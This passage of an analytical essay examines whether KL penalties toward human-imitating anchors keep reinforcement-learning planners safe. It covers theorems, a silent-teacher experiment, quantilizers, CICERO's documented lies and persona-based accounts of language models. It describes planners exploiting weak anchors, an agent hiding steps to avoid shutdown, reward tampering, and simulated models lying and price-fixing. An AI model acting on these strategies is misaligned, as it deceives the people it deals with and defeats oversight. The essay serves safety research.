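A long scheme would incur a very large penalty without the twins, but with them, the planner incurs nearly all of the penalty in the first few steps and almost none in the rest.

The planner can also wait before departing from human behavior. Imitating people uses none of its KL budget, so it can keep doing so until a suitably simple event occurs and then change its behavior.

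### Why more data helps so slowly

More data on human behavior would help if it covered every simple event, but new events keep occurring. Many simple things happen for the first time in the second month of a person's life, and decades later the new events are more complicated. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

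K(E) can grow very slowly as data accumulates. At any time step t, some power of two lies between t and 2t, and the step count reaching it will be an unprecedented event. A program needs little more than the number n to describe the event of reaching step 2ⁿ. The next such event has n = 20 after about a million steps and n = 40 after about a trillion. Doubling n adds roughly one bit to its description, so a million times more data raises K(E) for this event by only about one bit, or 0.7 nats.

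Cohen and colleagues prove a more extreme result, that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. In their result, the event may lie far in the future, perhaps beyond the agent's lifetime. But the example of the powers of two shows that this complexity grows very slowly even if the planner acts for only as long as the training record lasted.

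They also write that only the event's complexity changes as data accumulate, which seems slightly too strong. The value term contains the probability of the whole history, which keeps shrinking if the history contains anything unpredictable. Just describing how small that probability is can take about ten more bits, or seven nats, each time the history grows a thousandfold. The proven limit would then loosen faster than they suggest, though still only logarithmically.

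### Whether another measure would help

Despite the theorem, KL divergence is a better measure than total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A planner limited to a total variation distance of 0.01 from people can still cause a disaster 1% of the time, even if people never would. A KL penalty toward the same people would rule that disaster out.

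Cohen and colleagues prove that when a planner's total variation distance from its anchor is limited, the only actions that become more likely than under the anchor are those that maximize expected reward. This holds even when the anchor is a perfect copy of the trusted people. The limit controls how often the planner departs from human behavior, but each departure is to a reward-maximizing action, which is what the designers were trying to prevent.

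### A teacher who says nothing

To test whether a real model behaves similarly, Cohen and colleagues set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time, wrote the student's lines. A planner trained by reinforcement learning, with Mixtral as its anchor, wrote the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply was on a scale from 0 to 1, and the planner received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

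They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but they couldn't find a weight that worked. Once the planner found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept it from learning anything. So they built the planner to limit its total divergence over an episode to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

The planner, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tended to reply with empty messages as well, which the scoring model rated as neutral (0.5). Because empty turns are short, the planner could collect many of these rewards in one episode. With a budget of 20 nats, it switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for that switch, and the planner kept the conversation silent only some of the time.

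Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, as in the proof. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. Each percentage is how often it preferred the less optimized teacher of the two:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 10-nat planner | 84.7% | 71.0% |
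| Mixtral over the 20-nat planner | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat planner over the 20-nat planner | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The researchers also trained the planners further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total divergence budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though we might expect the tighter limit per token to make the longer conversations more like Mixtral's.

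Cohen and colleagues think the silent teacher is further from real teachers than from Mixtral. With a divergence of 10 nats, a planner can always do something that the anchor does in only one of every e¹⁰ (about 22,000) conversations. They doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the planner diverges by more than 10 nats from the people who produced the data, although it diverges from Mixtral by at most 10.

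This is plausible, but they did not check the training data. The argument also works best for a planner that is always silent, and the 10-nat planner was not. If a planner were silent in only half of its conversations, silence would have to be rarer than about one in two billion in the data for the planner to be more than 10 nats away. Blank lines are common in web text, such as forms and damaged transcripts, so some of the probability Mixtral gives to silence may come from real examples. In that case, Mixtral would be a faithful model of its data, and the mistake would be using such mixed data as a stand-in for a good teacher.

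### How much of the argument the experiment tested

Cohen and colleagues say that one premise remains untested, the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple. In the theorem, the dangerous policy is simple because a short program can specify it as "find whatever maximizes reward". Silence probably does earn close to the maximum in the experiment, but it is simple because Mixtral only had to continue a run of blank lines, not because of the reward it earns.

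The experiment did not test the effect of new events either. A student talking to a teacher is a familiar situation, and the planner still found a way to exploit the anchor with little penalty. The result is more worrying in one respect, because the problem did not depend on novelty. But it leaves open whether the anchor would have been even weaker after an unprecedented event.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that a planner can move a language model into a simple pattern that people rarely follow, and that the KL penalty then does little to bring it back. The harm was trivial, and Mixtral is far weaker than current models.

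### Whether real networks resemble the ideal predictor

The theorem applies to neural networks only to the extent that they, like the ideal predictor, keep some probability on simple changes of behavior. Researchers disagree about how close the resemblance is. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that training a language model is mathematically equivalent to approximating Solomonoff's weights. It finds that the approximation never gives a text more weight than Solomonoff's method would. But Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on a lower bound, a minimum weight that the network gives to every simple behavior.

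In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) tested how well 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predicted sequences of digits generated by a known class of programs. They compared the models with a simple method that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A predictor that is a weighted mixture and gives this method 10% of its weight can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind the method, however long the sequence. After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind, the median was 36.5 and the worst was 128.

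This matters because the twins argument relies on the same property. A mixture cannot fall far behind any program it contains, so it adapts quickly once a planner starts behaving like one of the twins. Over longer sequences, the three closest models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind the counting method, as if they gave it a weight between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 8,000. Other models kept falling further behind. If an anchor fails to adapt like this, the planner's divergence from it keeps growing and the penalty restrains the planner for longer.

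That is only partly reassuring. Mixtral adapted to the silent teacher within a few turns, so some inhuman patterns are easy for a model to pick up, even if others aren't. The models that Zenil and colleagues tested also gave some probability to continuations that none of the programs ever produces, and a planner can exploit an anchor that is permissive in this way.

A theoretical result helps explain why good average performance is weak evidence that a learned anchor will stay human in a new situation. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study predictors that fall slightly short of the ideal. Averaged over all environments, a small shortfall in training causes only a small additional error, but in a single environment with prior weight w, the additional error can be as large as the shortfall divided by w, up to a constant.

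For example, take a predictor of binary sequences whose total KL divergence from the ideal is at most 0.01 bits. After an opening that occurs once in a million sequences, it could treat the next 10,000 bits as coin flips and still stay within that limit. An unprecedented event is a rare opening of this kind. We can therefore infer little from a network's overall accuracy about how it behaves after such an event. It could be stricter or more permissive than the ideal predictor.

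Li and Teng also show that errors stay small in situations that are at most moderately more common in use than in training. This gives developers a reason to add training examples of rare but important situations. This approach helps only with situations they can foresee, but those may include many of the dangerous ones.

### Imitation without a planner

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a pure imitator is not dangerous. The twins may seem to imply otherwise, since a pure imitator assigns significant probability to people suddenly starting to maximize reward. Cohen and Hutter respond to David Krueger's argument that "do X optimally" is often a simpler description of someone's behavior than "do X as a human would", so a predictor that favors simplicity might predict optimal behavior instead.

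They reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data. The theory that people act like people in most contexts but like perfect optimizers in a few is more complicated than the theory that they always act like people. No one in the data has seized control of the world to make sure of finishing a task, so even very diligent human work is easy to tell apart from this kind of optimization.

Both claims can be true, because a low probability limits an imitator more than a planner. If the twins need 30 extra bits, their weight is about one in a billion, and an imitator that samples actions from its own predictions will almost never follow them. A planner can follow them every time for a penalty of 21 nats. On this account, the danger comes from adding a search for reward to an imitator that is safe enough by itself.

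### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but replacing the anchor with the pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda devised. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models of the demonstrator, while this one gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

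Suppose three models of a person are still plausible:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Model 2 | 85% | 15% | 0% | – |
| Model 3 | 70% | 20% | 10% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 70% | 15% | 0% | 15% |

The pessimistic imitator assigns action C zero probability because one plausible model predicts that the person would never take it. An ordinary imitator would assign it some probability, which a planner could exploit.

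To decide which models are plausible, the imitator ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. If α is small enough, the correct model of the demonstrator will probably stay in the set forever. More precisely, the chance of ever dropping the correct model is below δ if α is less than δ times its initial weight.

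Cohen and colleagues summarize the change from an ordinary imitator to a pessimistic one as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". As long as the correct model is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. The planner's divergence from the demonstrator is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, which an ordinary imitator doesn't guarantee. A limit of 10 nats from the imitator is therefore also a limit of 10 nats from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take some action, a planner with a finite divergence from the imitator can't take it either.

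The imitator asks for help less often over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cube of its probability of asking, summed over infinitely many steps, is finite, so the probability tends to zero. They also tested a toy version in which a travel agent chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent and asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, or roughly 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation. Clients would quit if the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes, but none quit in 20 runs.

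A travel agent with twelve adjustable preferences is much simpler than a person. An accurate model of a real demonstrator would probably need a very long program, so it would start with a tiny weight. The imitator would then need a tiny α, which would leave an enormous number of models in the set and might make it ask for help constantly. Nobody knows how to compute the set for models of this kind. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble (several networks trained to do the same task) might be a first approximation. But they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. If all the networks make the same mistake, taking the minimum across them doesn't correct it.

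The method also needs someone to answer the questions. In an extreme case, the plausible models' predictions differ so much that every action has zero probability, and the planner cannot act. A person can easily resolve this by saying what they would do in the new situation, but the answer is less clear for a task that no person knows how to do.

### Making new situations look dangerous

One of the researchers has since proposed an agent with no anchor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an idealized planner that maximizes reward most of the time but hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, when it expects things to go badly. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designers make the planner believe that a reward of −L is also possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the planner therefore has little to gain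 from trying something new compared with what it believes it could lose.

In the proof, the same uncertainty that weakens a learned anchor in new situations makes the planner hand control to its mentor. After an unprecedented event, the planner's world model still assigns some probability to simple programs in which that event brings a reward of −L forever. If L is a million, a probability of about two in a million is enough to lower the expected reward to −1, the level at which the mentor takes over.

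Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the planner will never cause a disaster E unless a mentor has caused it first, if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant. They also prove that the planner eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, even though the mentors act on a shrinking share of steps.

Each additional bit in the description of the disaster doubles the required L, and a larger L also makes the planner more cautious about harmless new situations. The planner is also impossible to compute exactly, and existing ideas for approximating it are very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the planner might also build a successor without the safeguard. A mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

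## What a penalty guarantees over long sequences of actions

If developers had an anchor that matched trustworthy people in every situation, a KL limit would keep the planner's behavior close to theirs. How much safety this provides depends on how many actions the limit has to cover and whether anyone can recognize a dangerous action before the planner takes it. Covering all the actions and recognizing the dangerous ones are both much easier in a board game.

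### Actions that nobody can list

In Diplomacy, a unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with ten units has roughly 140 trillion combinations to choose from. Bakhtin and colleagues note that on some turns a program cannot feasibly list them all. But the rules still define every combination, and each one moves pieces around a map of 75 provinces. A person could also read Diplodocus's whole shortlist before it moved. The game also ends. Tournament games had a 20% chance of stopping at the start of each game year from 1909 and 40% from 1913, so most were over within 24 rounds of movement orders.

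An agent that writes text and runs code also picks from a finite list at each step, its vocabulary of tokens. But a single token rarely has consequences. They usually come from the whole program or email, and no rulebook lists every possible program and its effects on the world.

A harmful plan may also consist of steps that each look ordinary. For example, an agent that manages a company's servers might earn more reward if nobody could switch it off. It could create a user account, copy a directory to a rented machine, schedule an overnight job and clear some old logs. Administrators do all of these things routinely, so a penalty that compares each step with what an administrator might do next could be small throughout.

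### From a KL limit to the chance of a disaster

Let B be the KL budget, the total divergence the planner may spend over a whole episode or lifetime. Let p be the probability that the anchor would cause some event, such as a disaster, and let a be the probability that the planner causes it. We can find the largest possible a in three steps:

- Sort all courses of action into those that lead to the event and those that don't. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, splits the KL divergence into one part for the change in the event's probability and two parts for changes in behavior within each group. The last two cannot be negative, so a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)) ≤ B.
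- Separate out the terms that contain p. The left side becomes a · ln(1/p) + (1 − a) · ln(1/(1 − p)), minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability a. That entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.69.
- Drop the second term, which is never negative, and rearrange.

The result is

a ≤ (B + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

With a budget of 10 nats and an event that the anchor causes one time in a million, the formula gives a ceiling of 77% on the event's probability. The formula slightly overestimates the ceiling, so the values in the table come from solving the first inequality exactly.

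| KL budget (nats) | Ceiling if the anchor's chance is one in a million | Ceiling if it is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 76% | 39% |
| 20 | 100% | 74% |
| 28 | 100% | 100% |

In the first three rows, making the event a million times rarer lowers the ceiling by only about half. With a budget of 10 nats, the anchor's chance of causing the event would have to be about one in 10⁴³⁷ to bring the ceiling down to 1%. Cohen and colleagues are right that a KL limit can keep unlikely disasters unlikely, but this requires a budget well below one nat unless the anchor gives the disaster zero probability.

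A planner reaches the ceiling by behaving exactly as the anchor does, except in how often it causes the event. Its disasters unfold in the same way as the anchor's rare ones, so the harmful behavior that requires the least divergence is also the hardest to recognize as inhuman.

The budget also limits harmful and useful events in the same way. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to solve math problems, applies the first inequality to getting the right answer. By that inequality, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries must move at least 5.9 nats to solve it 90% of the time. A budget of 5.9 nats would also let a one-in-a-million disaster happen up to 48% of the time.

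The actual risk can be lower than these ceilings, because a planner will use its KL budget to cause a disaster only if the disaster earns more reward than its other options. A fixed penalty weight can also protect better than a budget of the same size. Suppose a planner chooses a single response, with a reward between 0 and 1 and λ at 0.1. Its KL divergence from the anchor can be up to 10 nats, but the exact solution makes no response more than e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as it is under the anchor. An event with a one-in-a-million chance under the anchor therefore stays below 2.2%.

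That protection weakens as the task gets longer, because rewards add up while the penalty for a rare decision applies only once. Suppose the same agent does 100 tasks, normally scores 0.8 on each, and could score 1 on all of them by taking control of the scoring. If the anchor would take control one time in a million, the penalty for doing so is 1.4 points and the gain is up to 20.

### Small departures over many tokens

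The divergence of a whole sequence is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the sequences the planner produces. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes language models token by token, proves this and uses it to derive a limit on the whole sequence's divergence from a limit at each token. That limit gets looser as the sequence gets longer.

A limit of 0.001 nats per token is far stricter than the targets that Ziegler and colleagues used, which work out at 0.25 to 0.42 nats per token. But for an agent that writes 100,000 tokens, it adds up to 100 nats. Making a one-in-a-trillion event certain takes only about 28 nats, so the agent could make three such events certain and stay within the limit.

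If 0.001 is an average, the agent can copy the anchor almost all the time and use the 28 nats on a few decisive tokens. A hard cap on every token would prevent this, because the agent could raise a token with a one-in-a-trillion probability under the anchor to only about 0.006%. A hard cap does much less to stop a plan that works through many small shifts.

Small shifts can add up over a long sequence of actions. If the anchor flips a fair coin 100,000 times, a cap of 0.001 nats per flip lets the planner use a coin that lands heads 52.2% of the time, a bias nobody would notice over a few hundred flips. The anchor has less than a one in 10³⁶ chance of getting at least 52,000 heads, while the planner has about a 93% chance. An agent that advises someone over thousands of messages might similarly shift their opinions with a slant too slight to stand out in any one message.

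A planner selects small departures from the anchor for their combined effect, so they add up, and a plan made of ordinary steps may not be ordinary. If the departures were unrelated to one another, they would mostly cancel out, and it would be reasonable to expect the whole plan to usually be ordinary.

Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about total divergence rather than divergence per token. In their teaching experiment, doubling the length of the conversation with the same total divergence budget did not make silence less frequent.

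### Where the divergence is measured

Even a total budget covers only the situations in which developers measure the divergence. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a bound that is cruder than the one above but doesn't require knowing p. Under this bound, the rate of harmful responses can change by at most √(B/2). That allows a change of 22 percentage points at 0.1 nats, and any change at 2 nats or more. The paper notes that the bound applies to a fixed set of prompts and contexts. Its training penalty compares the two models with a guardrail in the context, so the penalty provides no bound for chats without a guardrail.

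The paper also shows why the gap can be large. For small changes to a model's weights, the divergence depends on how much those changes affect its responses to the training prompts. A change that barely affects those responses can be big and still incur almost no penalty, however much it affects responses to other prompts.

Cohen and colleagues avoid this in their theory by defining the divergence for the worst possible sequence of observations. Nobody could calculate that for an agent that browses the internet, since it would mean considering everything the agent might read.

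### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner called a quantilizer, which has a stronger guarantee. It ranks the anchor's actions by expected reward and samples from the best-scoring fraction q in proportion to the anchor's probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to reduce cancer rates. Causing more deaths from another illness might score well, but a quantilizer will rarely do that if people almost never would.

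With q at 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the top 1% of the anchor's probability and scales it up a hundredfold. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the anchor. The same bound applies to any event that depends on the action. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the anchor is therefore at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats, but a planner limited only to 4.6 nats of KL divergence can be far more dangerous. The table compares three limits that this quantilizer always satisfies, including one on the chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues use.

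| Limit on the planner | Ceiling for a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 1% |
| No action more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |

A designer using only a KL budget would have to set it at about 0.0004 nats to guarantee 0.01%. The quantilizer does better because it limits the probability ratio for every action, while a KL budget limits only the average of the ratio's logarithm.

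The guarantee extends to the size of the harm. If the anchor causes some average amount of damage that the reward ignores, a quantilizer causes at most 1/q times as much. Taylor showed that no other strategy gets more reward under the same limit on damage.

Carey adds the condition that actions can be much worse than the reward suggests but not much better. If some of people's actions do good that the reward doesn't count and others do damage it doesn't count, the average may look fine, but a quantilizer could keep the damaging actions and discard the good ones. When these hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

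### What a quantilizer needs in return

The guarantee has to apply to whole plans. A quantilizer that makes 20 decisions separately, choosing from the best half of actions each time (q = 0.5), can make a particular sequence about a million times as likely as it is under the anchor. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this compounding is probably one reason. To hold the overall factor to 100 across 1,000 decisions, the quantilizer could discard only the worst 0.5% of actions at each one. For tasks with many steps, Carey therefore defines an "action" as an entire policy.

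Thinking in whole policies also gives some grounds for optimism. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that policies which tamper with their own reward may be comparatively rare, because overriding a sensor can take a very deliberate sequence of actions. An agent that chose at random among high-scoring policies would then usually avoid tampering, though Everitt and colleagues accept that it might have to give up a lot of measured reward.

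The anchor also has to be very safe, because a quantilizer with q at 0.01 can make a disaster up to 100 times as likely as it is under the anchor. If people's plans cause a disaster one time in a million, running a million of them leads to one disaster on average, and running a million of the quantilizer's plans could lead to a hundred. A learned anchor makes this worse, because if it gives a 0.1% chance to something people would never do, the quantilizer may do it up to 10% of the time.

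Finally, a quantilizer can optimize only a little. If the scores of people's plans follow a normal distribution, a plan from the top 1% scores on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Lowering q from 1% to one in a million raises this to about 4.9, so the gain less than doubles while the possible damage grows ten thousand times.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games in which the reward was deliberately wrong. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but earned reward for leaning forward. The reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Carey approximated a quantilizer by training a network to imitate only the highest-scoring human recordings. These networks outperformed the reinforcement learners on all three tasks. The strictest version did substantially better at hopping than a network that imitated all the recordings, but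 quantilizers did somewhat worse than that baseline on the other two tasks. There may have been too little data, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four games.

### Limiting whole plans or their outcomes

For short responses, a guarantee like the quantilizer's is easy to get. Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues studied, chooses from n responses drawn from the anchor, so no response becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the anchor. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q at 0.01.

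Doing this with plans would mean carrying out a hundred plans in full, or simulating them accurately, before choosing one. An agent could instead draw a hundred written plans and pick the best, but the guarantee would then cover only the choice of written plan. Carrying out that plan might take thousands of further decisions that it does not specify. Training a network to behave like a quantilizer is no easier, and a contributor to a proposal for risk-averse AI describes it as an open problem in a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization.

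Developers could also limit how often the planner reaches each outcome, however it gets there, much as Laidlaw and colleagues do by comparing visited states. Such a limit would account for harm that builds up over many small steps, as long as the description of the outcome includes that harm. Finding the best policy under this limit is a standard linear programming problem in a small simulator with a known list of states. The open world has no such list, so someone has to decide which differences between outcomes matter. If the description leaves out who holds the passwords, for example, a change in who holds them would not count as a different outcome.

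The anchor's own rate of disasters is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a million, developers would need about three million complete trial runs without a disaster, each long enough for the damage to appear.

The most practical of these options is a fixed total budget, like the one in Cohen and colleagues' teaching experiment. It does not grow with the length of the episode. But to keep the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster below 1%, the budget would have to be about 0.08 nats for everything the agent does. If the budget resets with each conversation, an agent that leaves notes for its later self can divide a plan among many conversations. A thousand copies with 0.08 nats each have 80 nats in total, far more than they need to make a one-in-a-trillion joint plan certain.

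## Whether humanlike behavior implies benign aims

Limits on divergence protect people only if the anchor itself behaves well. A planner that is at most 100 times as likely as people to cause some harm is safe if people almost never cause it, but people lie and steal fairly often. An argument that a planner is safe because it is humanlike could rest on any of four claims:

- The planner acts as people do. Its choices would not look out of place in a record of human choices.
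- It acts as good people do, without the fraud and cruelty that such a record also contains.
- It has people's motives. If it keeps a promise, it does so for the reasons a person would, and not only because keeping it happens to score well.
- It would stay benign with more power than any person has had.

The prediction accuracy measured in the game studies is evidence only that an agent acts as people do. An agent gets as much credit for predicting a betrayal as for predicting a kept promise. Accuracy also reveals little about motives, since a shopkeeper may give correct change either out of honesty or to keep customers. In every game, the agent played by the same rules as everyone else and had no more power than a person in its position.

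### How the reward selects among human behaviors

Because the anchored solution weights actions exponentially by reward, it favors whichever of the things people do scores best.

Suppose an agent sells used cars, and its anchor imitates salespeople who are honest in 90% of sales, mislead the buyer in 9% and lie outright in 1%. If the average rewards are 0.5 for honesty, 0.6 for misleading the buyer and 0.8 for lying, the formula gives:

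| Penalty weight λ | Honest | Misleading | Outright lie | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 18% | 15% | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 16% | 12% | 72% | 2.8 |

At λ = 0.05 the agent lies in most of its sales, but each lie is one a human salesperson might tell, so no single transcript would seem inhuman to a reader. If honesty had the highest reward, the same formula would make the agent more honest than the people it imitates.

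Something similar can happen when the goal comes from an instruction instead of a reward. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximize a business's profit. The model fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs, as some human business owners have done.

### CICERO's promises

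The best-documented case from the game studies is CICERO, an agent that achieved strong results in full Diplomacy by negotiating with other players. Its designers, Bakhtin and colleagues, wrote that although dishonesty is common in the game, it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

CICERO's designers tried to make it honest by tying its messages to its plans. Its language model writes each message to fit an "intent", a set of orders for CICERO and for the player it is writing to. To teach the model this connection, the designers labeled messages from human games with the orders each one implied. They produced the labels with a second model, trained only on turns where a lie detector classified the player as truthful about their orders. During play, the planner supplies the orders CICERO currently intends to give. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that this makes CICERO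 as honest as possible but can reveal an attack to its victim, so a filter blocks messages that would hurt CICERO's position.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went through transcripts of the games and concluded that CICERO was "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so the charge does not depend on whether CICERO has beliefs or desires. Their examples include:

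- Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection against any such invasion. When England had accepted the promise, CICERO let Germany know that the attack could go ahead.
- Playing as Austria, it broke a nonaggression agreement with Russia. When the player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.
- After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where CICERO had been. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

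The usual defense is that CICERO says what it intends at the time and later changes its plan. The planner recomputes CICERO's intended moves whenever it sends or receives a message, and CICERO plays the latest ones at the end of the turn. A sincere statement can therefore become false within minutes. This could explain the broken agreement with Russia, but Park and colleagues argue it cannot explain the North Sea case, because CICERO had already planned the attack with Germany when it reassured England.

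The argument is strong but not conclusive. CICERO's plan could have changed twice. Also, the planner supplies only the orders for the current turn, while a model that imitates people supplies those for future turns. If the promise to England concerned a later turn, it may just have been what a person would say at that point, and not part of a plan. The messages alone are not enough to establish what CICERO intended when it sent each one.

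The explanation hardly matters to England. A promise is useful because it limits what someone will do later, and an agent that replans after every message offers little assurance that it will keep one. The anchor helps a bit because it takes the conversation into account, which lowers the probability it gives to orders that break a promise. CICERO chooses its own orders with λ at 0.003. If people in its position would break a promise one time in a hundred, the extra penalty for breaking it is 0.003 × ln 99, or about 1.4 percentage points of expected score. CICERO will betray an ally whenever its expected gain is larger than that. Bakhtin and colleagues also say that CICERO did not model how its messages affect relationships over the rest of the game, so its planning probably gave little weight to lost trust.

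The girlfriend story is different because it had nothing to do with CICERO's orders. The lie detector checked only whether players were truthful about their moves, so it did little to prevent other kinds of lies. A person returning late to an online game might well say the same thing, often truthfully. The story was false when CICERO told it, and a more accurate imitator of people would be no less likely to tell it.

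In a later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often CICERO broke its commitments. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of CICERO. They trained a program to extract the moves that players committed to in their messages, then compared these with the orders the players gave.

| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment |
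|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 0.76% |
| CICERO to another copy | 0.57% |
| A person to CICERO | 1.2% |
| A person to another person | 1.5% |

CICERO appears to have broken its word about half as often as people did. The measurement is rough, since about half of the detection program's findings were false alarms, and the program could not detect insincere offers of an alliance. The result is still compatible with the transcripts, because one well-timed broken commitment is enough, and CICERO sent about 130 messages per game in the 2022 league, so a rate of 0.76% would mean roughly one broken commitment per game.

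Human players judged 14.4% of CICERO's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They knew that some of their opponents were AIs, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which ones. They also lied to CICERO more often than to each other, with 273 deliberate lies in 5,151 messages to CICERO (5.3%) and 45 in 2,276 messages to people (2.0%).

At best, anchoring to Diplomacy players produces an agent that behaves like one, and good players sometimes betray their allies. This isn't a moral failing in people, because everyone has agreed to a game in which lying is allowed, and most players go back to being honest when it ends. But the training data contain only what they did during the game, so an anchor built from those data gives no reason to expect honesty anywhere else. If CICERO was more honest than its human opponents, this was probably because its designers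 controlled its messages, not because it was close to human play.

### Characters in a language model

Language models learn from many more kinds of human behavior than a Diplomacy agent does. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, offer the persona selection model as an account of what language models may learn. In this account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many different characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines, because it has to predict what each would say next. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

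If this is right, it gives some support to the claim that a language model has human motives. A model that plays a kind, honest character should behave in new situations roughly as such a person would, because the same character determines its behavior there.

Some of the evidence comes from an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a language model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests could make it express a desire to harm people or take over the world, though the code mentions neither. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training strengthens malicious characters in general. Writing insecure code on request is consistent with being helpful, so their explanation also fits a follow-up result that training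 on the same code does not make the model broadly malicious when the user explicitly asks for insecure code.

Studies of the networks' internal workings support the same conclusion. One study, cited by Marks and colleagues, found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that controls much of its emergent misalignment and also appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Another study found an internal direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in models before they learn to be assistants, and helpful human professionals lie close to the Assistant's end of it.

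None of this implies that the character will be good. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, which would make it easier to recognize but no less dangerous. The character also doesn't have to be human. When they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. They think it very unlikely that anything in its later training encouraged this goal, which is common in stories about AI takeovers.

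A KL penalty also does little to keep the model in one character. Adopting a malicious character adds divergence mainly at the start of a response. After that, the anchor itself predicts that the character will continue, much as Mixtral predicted more silence once the teacher had been silent.

### Agency outside the character

A language model might also have aims that belong to none of its characters. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether it does, and describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters in a way that serves some goal.

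Their example of the last possibility has two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system still deceives the user, but someone who checked each character for honesty would find nothing wrong, because Bob really doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and neither character lies.

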